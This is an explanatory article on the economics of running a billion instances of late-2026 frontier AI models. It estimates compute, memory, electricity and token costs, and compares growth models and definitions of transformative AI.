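# Would a Billion Instances of Current AI Models Transform the Economy, and What Would Limit Their Effect?

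## What would a billion instances be, and what counts as transformative?

The economics of transformative AI is the study of how very capable AI systems would change output, work and incomes. In one thought experiment about current AI, a billion copies of models as capable as the best of late 2026 run at once, and any firm or household can hire them. The economy might change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, or it might grow a little faster and otherwise carry on as before. People disagree partly about facts concerning the models, firms and the law, and partly about what a billion copies would amount to and how large a change counts as "transformative".

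The models considered here are large language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and other data and then produce text, computer code and commands. AI developers call the most capable ones at any given time frontier models. In December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They work as agents, which means that a user sets a goal and the model plans, searches, writes and runs programs, and checks the results over many steps, alone or in teams of copies. They often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. They still make mistakes, and they need machines to do physical work such as laying bricks or drawing blood.

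### What an instance is

An instance is one running copy of a trained model, working on its own stream of tasks. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto chips and feeds in text, and the model answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. One set of weights in memory can serve many instances at once, each with its own instructions, files and record of the work so far.

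*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024), a pseudonymous post on the internet forum LessWrong, estimates how many instances of a model could run on the chips used to train it. An Nvidia H100 chip could produce about 2,000 tokens a second with a model of 70 billion weights, enough for 50 instances at 40 tokens a second each. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model of that size on a cluster of about 24,000 chips, which could therefore run about 1.2 million instances. A larger model needs more computing power per instance, so the figure does not apply to the frontier models of 2026.

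Devrandom argued from this that a million copies of a model with human-level general ability might together form a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any person's. Within ten days, a commenter disagreed in a reply that contains an early statement of the hypothetical. The commenter did not deny that "a billion copies of GPT-5 running concurrently" would bring major changes, but did not expect such a world to produce a single coherent superintelligence. GPT-5 was still a future model at the time, and OpenAI released it in August 2025.

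Other replies under *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* discussed what so many copies could do together. Because the copies have identical weights, an operator who improves one can give the improvement to all of them at once, but they also share the same blind spots, whereas a million people would have different ones. One commenter saw little sign that many copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 working together made a much smarter system. This commenter expected that once AI reached human-level general ability, copies would combine much as people do in an organisation, which does far more work than one member but is not much smarter. Another thought that a million extra human-level minds would have a large economic effect but would not necessarily be transformative.

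One instance may also do more or less work than one person. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, describes how an AI could split into ten copies, follow ten lines of thought, read all the results and then split again. Those ten instances would together be doing one person's job. A better unit for comparison with human labour is the worker-equivalent, the amount of AI activity that does as much of a given kind of work as one full-time person. An instance might be worth many worker-equivalents in translation but none in plumbing.

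More than a billion people already use AI, but a billion instances running continuously would provide far more model time than those people use. Suppose, for illustration, that each of a billion users makes ten requests a day and each request occupies a model for thirty seconds. Each user would need five of the day's 1,440 minutes, so about 3.5 million instances running without a break could serve everyone. A billion instances would supply nearly 300 times as much model time. Each would run 168 hours a week, and together they would work as many hours as 4.2 billion people on forty-hour weeks, in a world of just over 8 billion people. Occasional users also do much of the work themselves by deciding what to ask and judging the answers. Keeping a billion instances in continuous use would require a continuous supply of tasks worth paying for and some way of checking the results.

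### Three versions of the question

Models are frozen if they get no more capable than those of late 2026. In the narrowest version of the question, the billion instances would be frozen models running in today's products, such as chat assistants and coding agents, at firms whose software, procedures and job descriptions assume human staff. An instance that can review a contract is of little use if it cannot open the system that holds the contract, or if company rules require a lawyer to read every page anyway.

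Even if the models stay frozen, the answer may change as developers spend years building products on them and firms spend years reorganising. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, written by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek for a US National Bureau of Economic Research conference volume, describes a theoretical model of this effect by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb. In that model, AI provides "genius on demand". In the short run much of the genius goes to waste, because managers have designed their workflows so that nobody needs to solve an unusual problem. In the long run they redesign the workflows and put the new supply to use, although the AI is no more capable than before.

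In the broadest version, the instances also do research, including on AI, and improve their successors, so the models are no longer frozen. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) describes a loop that might follow, in which more ideas lead to more output, more output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. A commenter on LessWrong doubted this, arguing that the copies would turn to AI research only if it paid better than their other work, and that if it paid that well, many more of the world's 8 billion people might already be doing it. One reply may be that few people can do such research and training them takes decades, whereas a copy of a capable model is ready at once.

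Forecasters seldom specify which version they mean, and some assume a different technology. Brynjolfsson asked the economists at the Bureau's 2025 conference to start from "a country of geniuses in a data center". Agrawal and colleagues take the phrase to mean millions of systems that match or surpass the brightest people in almost every cognitive field and work 10 to 100 times faster. That is fewer than a billion copies, but each is much more capable than a frozen model. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, goes further and considers AI and robots that could eventually replace physical as well as cognitive labour. Estimates at the other end of the range cover what existing tools add to existing jobs. Forecasts of small gains from those tools and of explosive growth from self-improving research can therefore both be correct.

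### GDP, productivity and tasks

Most answers are figures for economic output. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, and real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation. Gross world product is the sum of all countries' GDP. GDP per person is the usual rough measure of how rich a country is, though it leaves out much that people value, including free digital services.

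Output can grow because people work more, because they have more machines, or because they get more out of both. Total factor productivity (TFP) captures the last of these: it is output per unit of labour and capital combined. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes its growth as the increase in output that comes from innovation, including technological progress. A textbook version of the relation is

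Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A is TFP. The exponents are the shares of income that go to capital and to labour. If output grows by 3% in a year while capital grows by 3% and labour by 1%, then capital accounts for 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points and labour for 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The remaining 1.2 points are TFP growth.

Growth accounting treats chips and data centres as capital (K). If firms spend heavily on them and output rises, it attributes some of the rise to K and only the remainder to TFP (A). An AI boom could therefore raise GDP more than TFP.

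Economists usually estimate AI's effect on output by breaking work down into tasks. A task is a kind of work, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history, and a job is a bundle of tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy this way. It uses "instance" to mean a single performance of a task, such as one contract review, and not a running copy of an AI model. The inputs include the number of tasks AI affects, how widely firms use AI for those tasks, the gain on each task, and the split between automation and augmentation. AI automates contract review if it does the review in place of a lawyer, and augments it if the lawyer still does the review but gets through more contracts with AI's help. Both can raise output, but in the model, workers displaced by automation have to look for jobs elsewhere.

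### How large a change is transformative?

The loosest definition compares AI's effects with those of major turning points in economic history. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that would bring about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) similarly describes a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution "but with far greater speed and scope".

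The comparison conveys the scale but is hard to apply. By Korinek's figure, living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. Over 250 years, that averages only 1.2% a year, slower than rich countries grew in the twentieth century. Historians of technology also draw the boundaries differently. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes Ayres's scheme, which counts five technological transformations since 1770 and equates the first two with the Industrial Revolution.

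Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI, as Davidson reports it, as AI that makes gross world product grow by roughly 20 to 30% a year. That is about ten times the present rate of about 3%. Davidson uses "explosive growth" for anything above 30%. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, so reaching Cotra's threshold would mean one more increase of about the same proportion. However, the world economy has never grown as fast as 20 to 30% a year, which is one of the objections Davidson considers.

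*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) uses productivity instead. Its definition, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports it, requires AI to raise TFP growth to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. Taking 1% a year as a round figure for that average, the threshold is 3 to 5% a year. Output would grow faster, because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital. In the textbook relation above, once capital grows in step with output, growth in output per worker equals TFP growth divided by labour's share. With a labour share of 0.6, that is 5 to 8.3% a year. The result is approximate, and AI may well lower labour's share, but it is far below Cotra's 20 to 30%, so an economy could meet the productivity definition without coming near hers.

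Others would count tasks, and the investor Vinod Khosla has suggested a threshold of 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an earlier draft of their agenda, point out that this measure is flawed because the set of tasks people do changes as machines take some over. Machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of what people did in 1800. The three economists do not expect any single indicator to provide a sharp boundary.

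### What the growth rates mean

An economy that grows at a rate g for T years ends up (1 + g)^T times as large, so to become M times as large it must grow at a rate of M^(1/T) − 1. For example, income per person must grow by 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7% a year, to double in 15 years, and by 16.6% a year to increase tenfold in the same time.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 15 years | What grows at this rate |
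|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | GDP per person in the leading economies since about 1900 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 times | World output in recent times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | An economy that doubles in 15 years |
| 5 to 8.3% | 14 to 9 years | 2.1 to 3.3 times | Output per worker, with TFP growth at 3 to 5 times a 1% average |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | An economy that grows tenfold in 15 years |
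| 20 to 30% | 3.8 to 2.6 years | 15 to 51 times | World output at Cotra's threshold |

At 2% growth a year, people would be 1.35 times as rich after 15 years even without AI. For them to be twice as rich by then, AI would have to make the economy about 49% larger than it would otherwise have been. For them to be ten times as rich, it would have to make the economy more than seven times as large.

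A high growth rate in one year also differs from a high level of output. Korinek and colleagues use the word "transformative" only for the most extreme of their three scenarios, in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and US GDP is by then growing at 15% a year. Yet GDP in 2030 is only 32% higher than it would have been without AI, because the fast growth has only just begun. The distinction matters most for frozen models. A fixed number of instances with fixed abilities could raise output substantially while firms learn to use them, but that growth would end once firms had found all the work the instances could do. Frozen models might double the size of an economy and still fail a test that requires 20% growth year after year.

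If annual US productivity growth rose from 1.5 to 2.2% and stayed there, a scenario Syverson (2026) considers, productivity after 15 years would be about 11% higher than if growth had stayed at 1.5%. The recent acceleration in US productivity growth began when AI investment was still small relative to the economy, so AI is unlikely to have started it, though Syverson thinks AI may be contributing by now.

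## How many instances could be run today, and at what cost?

In December 2026, the world's data centres could perhaps run 10 to 60 million instances of a frontier model if they used every AI chip for nothing else, far short of a billion. A billion instances would cost more than $60 trillion a year at current list prices, compared with world output of a little over $100 trillion. Companies are installing chips quickly, and the price of a given level of performance is falling even faster.

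### From chips to workers

The amount of human work that AI chips can do depends on how many tokens they can produce in a day and how many tokens a model needs to do a person's daily work. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated the first number for OpenAI and the second for its model GPT-5. Epoch counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a newer chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3.

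Press reports suggested that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents running its models for users. Epoch AI assumed that chips serving a language model reach 5 to 30% of their peak speed, which gives about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage gave a similar estimate. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as much again for customers who connect their own software to the model, that makes 20 trillion tokens. The two estimates combined gave 19 trillion tokens a day.

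The number of tokens in a day's human work is much less certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and at that rate OpenAI's output would match 80 million workers. Epoch AI also used tests by METR, which measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so a day's work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output would match only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a median estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. These estimates apply only to tasks that the model can do.

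*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal website 01.me, gives a much lower figure of 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. It assumes that each worker produces 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week, or about 58 million tokens a month. That is within the range that METR's tests imply, so the post's figure is lower because it estimates a smaller total supply of tokens. Its 6.8 million workers would together produce about 390 trillion tokens a month, less than the 570 trillion that Epoch AI's figures imply for OpenAI alone. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, which suggests that the post's figure is too low, although Google's total probably includes text the models read as well as text they wrote.

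### What today's chips could run

OpenAI has grown since that estimate. It had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and used about half of its computing power that year to run models for users. Half of its chips would be 1.8 times the number in the earlier estimate, which by itself would raise the total from 7 million digital workers to about 13 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were probably in operation. If all 16 million had run GPT-5 as OpenAI's chips did, they would have supplied about 230 million worker-equivalents, but many were used to train models or select posts and advertisements for social media users.

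A frontier agent also needs far more hardware than a chat with GPT-5. To produce each token, a chip has to read from memory both the model's weights and the KV cache, which stores the results of processing everything the instance has read and written so far. Many instances can share one reading of the weights, but each needs its own cache. The cache is small in a short chat but very large after an agent has worked for hours on a big codebase, at which point memory rather than arithmetic determines how many instances fit on a chip.

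In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) based a newer estimate on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, because its scarcity limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 and calculated how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips it would supply. They then used tests of how fast such chips serve models to estimate how many agents the chips could run. The result, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is 33 to 171 million agents running frontier models at once. Working 168 hours a week, they would put in as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time workers. With cheap models instead, the same hardware could support nearly 2 billion agents at the upper bound, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

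A billion frontier instances would thus need 6 to 30 times all the AI hardware shipped in those three years. The estimate also gives a rough figure for today. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales from 2025 to 2027 will total about 130 million H100-equivalents, so each can run 0.25 to 1.3 frontier agents. (Devrandom's figure for a model with 70 billion weights was 50.) If the computing power in operation has grown nearly as fast in 2026 as it did in 2025, it is now about 45 million H100-equivalents, enough for roughly 11 to 59 million frontier agents.

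### What a billion instances would cost

Suppose an instance produces 50 tokens a second without a break. This speed is realistic, since *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produces 52.8 tokens a second. Over the 31.5 million seconds in a year, one instance would produce about 1.6 billion tokens.

US businesses paid an average of $0.68 per million tokens in September 2026, down from $1.15 in March, according to *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, a letter from the payments company Ramp. At that price, one instance would cost about $1,070 a year and a billion would cost $1.1 trillion, about as much as the world now invests in AI chips and data centres in a year. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, a billion instances would cost about $24 trillion a year.

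Ramp's average is much too low for this purpose. It covers every model that businesses use, and frontier models accounted for only 45% of the tokens. It also includes input, the text a model reads, which costs far less than output. Most of an agent's input is text it has already read, because its software sends the model the whole record of the work so far at each step. The provider charges less for the part already in the cache. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, while people used 1.4 trillion, and that most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read. According to Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?*, businesses paid $0.62 per million tokens in April 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a list price of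 $3.00. Ramp attributes the gap to caching.

The list prices of the best models are higher. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 for cached input and $40 for output, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, except that cached input costs $0.40. It lists output from the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at $10. At $40 per million tokens, the output of one instance would cost about $63,000 a year, and the output of a billion instances would cost about $63 trillion.

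The input is extra. Imagine an agent for which 95% of all tokens are cached input, 4% are new input and 1% are output. At Fable 5.2's prices, a million of its tokens would cost

0.95 × $0.20 + 0.04 × $8 + 0.01 × $40 = $0.91

This is close to the $1.00 per million tokens that businesses paid in April for Claude Opus 4.6, so the mix of tokens is plausible. Only 10,000 of each million tokens are output, so the agent costs $91 per million output tokens. A billion such agents would cost $143 trillion a year, more than the world economy produces.

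| Price per million output tokens | Basis | One instance for a year | A billion instances for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.68 | Ramp's average for all tokens, September 2026 | $1,070 | $1.1 trillion |
| $10 | GPT-6.2 Sol, output only | $15,800 | $16 trillion |
| $15 | Illustration | $23,700 | $24 trillion |
| $40 | Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, output only | $63,100 | $63 trillion |
| $91 | Claude Fable 5.2, with the input of the imagined agent | $143,500 | $143 trillion |

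Real agents would cost somewhat less than the figures in the last two rows, because they spend part of their time waiting for programs to run or web pages to load and produce nothing while they wait. OpenAI also takes 40% off the price of some work that can wait up to eight hours. But these are prices for today's quantities, and a buyer who tried to hire a billion instances at once would push them up.

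Even at list price, an instance can cost less than a person for some tasks. Epoch AI compared an hour of debugging by a software engineer, at $50 to $100, with the same work by GPT-5, at $1 to $10. GPT-5's output cost $10 per million tokens, so a model priced at $40 per million would cost $4 to $40 if it needed as many tokens. At 50 tokens a second, an instance would do 0.18 to 1.8 hours of such work in an hour. Running all 168 hours of the week, it would match 0.8 to 7.6 full-time engineers on the tasks it can do. Many firms could therefore profit from using instances at prices that would make a billion of them unaffordable for the world. But much of the world's work pays far less than $50 an hour, and frontier instances would often cost more than the people who do it now.

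### Chips and electricity

A billion instances at 50 tokens a second would produce about 4,300 trillion tokens a day, about 230 times OpenAI's output in the 2025 estimate. If they ran GPT-5 the way OpenAI did then, they would need about 110 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a billion instances would need about 120 GW. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold up to 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and other equipment.

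Agents running on the frontier models of 2026 would need much more. At 0.25 to 1.3 agents per H100-equivalent, a billion agents would need between 760 million and 3.9 billion H100-equivalents. At OpenAI's 2025 power use per H100-equivalent, they would draw roughly 800 to 4,300 GW. The world's power stations produce about 3,500 GW on average. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the actual draw would be lower, but still far beyond any published plan. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI, and outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026.

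OpenAI's spending on computing provides a check on the list prices. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when it had an average of about a million H100-equivalents. That is about $15,000 for each. At that rate, a billion instances of GPT-5 would cost about $1.6 trillion a year, and a billion frontier agents would cost between $11 trillion and $59 trillion. The upper end is close to the $63 trillion estimated from list prices. So even if developers gave up all their profit, a billion frontier agents would probably still cost more than $10 trillion a year with today's hardware and software.

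### What money can buy, and how soon

Money works fastest on chips that already exist. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. There is plenty left to bid for, because the five largest frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But such deals add nothing to the total, and competition for chips has already raised the price of renting them by about 30% in 2026, Epoch AI reports. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, as Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?*

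New data centres take longer, but rich companies have built them quickly. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Installing the chips adds little delay once they arrive. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Adding hundreds of gigawatts is much harder than tripling from a small base, and would require new power stations and transmission lines as well as buildings.

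Memory is harder to buy. A new memory factory usually takes two years or more to build and bring into production, so for now extra spending mostly raises prices. The market researcher TrendForce forecasts that sales of DRAM, the main kind of working memory, will quadruple to $619 billion in 2026 and rise another 46% in 2027. Factories cannot quadruple their output in a year, so most of the increase in 2026 must come from higher prices, and TrendForce expects prices to keep rising through 2027. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by economists at the US Federal Reserve (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that data centres and AI software have raised some prices enough to affect overall inflation.

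Eventually money becomes a limit. US spending on computing power for AI rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI. Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, which is nearly 1% of world output and takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. Epoch AI calculates that if the leading developers come to use most of the world's chips, this investment would have to more than double every year for their computing power to keep quadrupling. The world could not afford that for long unless AI were already making the economy grow much faster.

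Growth in raw computing power understates growth in the capacity to run agents, which also depends on the chips' memory and the links between chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year after 2027, the chips for a billion frontier instances would exist by early 2029 on the optimistic end of the memory-based estimate and by early 2030 on the pessimistic end. If it grew 2.6-fold a year instead, the chips would exist by late 2029 and mid-2031, respectively.

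Cheaper models could bring the date forward. Even if the models' abilities are frozen, their cost can keep falling as developers find smaller models and better software that do the same work. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. If this continued, the $63 trillion bill would be about $5 trillion after one year and less than $400 billion after two. A buyer who always uses the newest model saves much less. Anthropic, for example, cut the price of output by only 20% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

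Costs may fall more slowly in practice. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, without other savings, the bill would still be $7 trillion after two years. Much of the fall in cost comes from distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks but are more brittle in use, and that models below some size may not be able to act as capable general agents. A billion instances that match Fable 5.2 on benchmarks could therefore be affordable years before a billion that can do the same work.

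## Why might a billion instances transform the economy?

If a billion instances could do any job, they would greatly enlarge the world's workforce, and firms could spend the profits on running more of them. Copies of a model also have advantages that people lack, because they all share one training run. Two researchers at Anthropic have argued that AI could take over most office work even if its algorithms never improved again. The three arguments assume different things about what AI can do, and only parts of each hold for the models of late 2026.

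### Labour that firms can buy

The world's workforce is over three billion people. Suppose it is 3.5 billion, and the instances add a billion worker-equivalents that can do any kind of work. Labour then grows by 29%. In the textbook relation Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6, output rises by 16% if the stock of machines and buildings stays the same, and by 29% once that stock has grown in proportion. If the instances worked at human speed around the clock, they would match 4.2 billion full-time workers. Output would then rise by 60% at first and eventually reach 2.2 times its present level, a huge but one-time gain.

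Growth could continue if firms kept buying more AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, explain why this would differ from ordinary investment. When a country doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, the textbook relation implies that output rises by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 32%. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds only 32%. Because of these diminishing returns, a country cannot grow quickly for long just by building more machines. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, summarising the paper, describes labour as probably the only major input that spending cannot readily increase. If AI could replace workers, firms could buy more labour too. Doubling their machines and AI labour together would double output, and the extra output would pay for the next doubling.

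To see how fast such an economy might grow, Erdil and Besiroglu used a model with no technological progress at all. Society saves a share s of its income and spends it on machines and AI workers. Output grows by more than 30% a year if the hardware and electricity for one AI worker cost less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

With a saving rate of 20%, which is normal for a Western country, the limit is about $15,000. The two researchers estimated that the actual cost is also about $15,000, based on the price of enough computation to match a human brain performing 10^15 operations a second. If the brain performs 10^16, the cost is ten times as high and such growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. They also assumed that chips and machines hardly wear out. If this equipment lost 30% of its value each year, the saving rate would have to double to 40%, a level that some East Asian countries have reached.

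The hardware needs of real agents give a better basis for the calculation than a guess about brains. By the memory-based estimate in the previous section, one frontier agent needs between 0.8 and 4 H100-equivalents. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an H100 with three years of electricity at $60,000, so an agent would cost $48,000 to $240,000. Each agent works as many hours as 4.2 full-time workers, which brings the cost to between $11,000 and $57,000 per full-time worker. The limit of $15,000 lies inside this range, so cost alone does not rule the argument out. Current models fall much further short of the argument's other assumption, that AI can do whatever workers do, including physical work, for which firms would also need to buy robots.

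Growth would accelerate if the AI workers also did research. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, which uses an estimate of how quickly new ideas are becoming harder to find in the US, doubling the resources for research eventually raises TFP by about 25%. Doubling machines and AI labour would then multiply output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, and each doubling would come sooner than the last. They conclude that growth above 30% a year is about as likely as not this century if AI becomes able to do most or all economic tasks, and they think regulation is unlikely to prevent it. Epoch AI later built similar reasoning into GATE, a simulation of AI investment and growth.

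*The Great Inflection* (2023) is a debate between Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Besiroglu about whether AI that can do anything a person can would make the economy grow at ten times its usual rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65% and Clancy at 10 to 20%. Clancy pointed out that machines had already taken over much of the work of dockers, assembly-line workers and human calculators, and that firms could build as many of those machines as they liked, yet US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. Besiroglu replied that each earlier machine automated a small part of production and forced firms to make expensive changes to everything around it, whereas such AI would take over many tasks at once. This reply is much weaker for the models of 2026, because firms have to rearrange work around them, as they did around earlier machines.

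### If instances can do only part of the work

Suppose half of labour's contribution to output comes from tasks that instances can do. Doubling the machines and the instances then raises output by 2^0.7, or 62%, instead of doubling it. Firms can still grow by buying more AI labour, but they again face diminishing returns. Besiroglu made a similar concession in the debate. He thought that if AI could do 75% of all tasks, the economy might need ten times as many digital workers to get the same benefit as from doubling all human labour.

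A large one-off gain is still possible. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate it for an economy in which AI does unlimited amounts of some tasks and everyone who used to do them moves to the rest. If people still have to do a share f of the tasks, output is multiplied by

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. For example, let f be one half and σ be 0.5. Output doubles because twice as many people now work on each remaining task, and it doubles again because the other half of the tasks has become free and plentiful. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour in the US, which the paper uses as a guide, run from 0.45 to 0.87.

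A billion instances are still a limited supply, however. The last column of the table applies the same model to that supply, which matches 4.2 billion full-time workers, alongside 3.5 billion people.

| Share of work AI can do | Unlimited AI, σ = 0.67 | Unlimited AI, σ = 0.5 | Unlimited AI, σ = 0.33 | A billion instances, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
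| 50% | 8 times | 4 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 times |
| 75% | 64 times | 16 times | 8 times | 2.2 times |
| 90% | 1,000 times | 100 times | 32 times | 2.2 times |

With a billion instances, output stops rising once AI can do about 55% of all work, because there are too few instances to do more. The enormous figures in the other columns require far more than a billion instances. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge this limit. They thought all the computing hardware of 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, which would add little to a workforce of billions.

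The calculation also rests on other favorable assumptions. It assumes that an accountant can become a nurse or a builder without loss, and it uses one average elasticity, although a few indispensable tasks may hold back production much more than the average suggests. Clancy noted that most tasks today require someone to do something in the physical world, so even 25% may be optimistic for a model that works only through a computer.

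It is also uncertain whether more of the same labour can make people much richer. When a population doubles, output may double too, but income per person stays the same. Instances need no food or housing, so people would share what the instances produce, but people might soon have enough of the existing goods and want better ones instead. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would be much harder if AI could not speed up research. They add that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply GDP many times and require no inventions. This suggests that frozen models could still add a lot to output. But rich people live in large houses and employ others to cook, clean and drive for them, and an instance cannot build a house or do those jobs without a robot.

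### One training run for every copy

Developers train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips, a far larger investment than anyone could justify for one person's education. The investment makes sense because every copy of the model benefits from the training. Epoch AI calls this property "train once, deploy many" and argues that it gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the computing power more than doubles the output.

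The argument starts from two assumptions. Running twice as many copies of a model produces twice as much work. And developers can trade training against running costs, for instance by training a small model for longer so that it matches a larger one. If they use ten times as much computing power for training, they can get the same work from 10^c times less when they run the model. Together these imply that

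output ∝ I × T^c

where I is the computing power that runs the model and T is the computing power that trained it. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, though with substantial uncertainty. Imagine a developer that spends 10^26 operations on training and another 10^26 on running the model. If it doubles both, it has twice as many copies and each does twice as much work per unit of computing power, so output is four times as high for twice the total. If c were only 0.5, output would be 2.8 times as high.

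The trade-off usually works over only a few orders of magnitude, after which more training no longer makes up for less computing power when running the model. Epoch AI leaves out the fall in prices that would follow if AI suddenly produced four times as many lines of code. The argument covers only work that the model can do, so for a job that is half automated, it applies only to the automated half.

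If the models are frozen, nobody uses the extra chips to train a more capable one, and doubling the number of instances at most doubles the output. But developers could still train a model with the same abilities that is cheaper to run, and a billion instances would give them a strong reason to try. The output of a billion instances would cost $63 trillion a year at list prices, so a 1% saving would be worth $630 billion, more than half of what the world now invests in AI chips and data centres in a year.

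Copying has other benefits that do not depend on progress. An employer has to choose among applicants who vary in skill and care, but Erdil and Besiroglu note that an operator can find the best system and run as many copies as the available chips can support. If someone develops better instructions for reviewing contracts, every instance doing that work can have them the same day.

Copies that learned from experience would have a much larger advantage, because they could pool what they learned. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher at Anthropic, suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025 that this would matter even if they learned a thousand times less efficiently than people. A billion instances accumulate a billion hours of experience every hour, equal to 12,500 working lives of 80,000 hours each. At a thousandth of human efficiency, they would still learn the equivalent of more than 12 working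 lives every hour. However, a frozen model's weights do not change while it works, so its copies can share notes and instructions but cannot pool skills in this way.

### Office work with today's algorithms

In the same interview, Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken made a claim that doesn't depend on AI being able to do every job or on any further breakthrough. Douglas expected "a drop-in white collar worker", an AI that a firm could put straight into an office job. He thought this was very likely within two years (by May 2027) and almost certain within five. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic researchers predict a ‘pretty terrible decade’ for humans*, printed the phrase as "a drop in white-collar workers", which changed a forecast about AI into one about employment.

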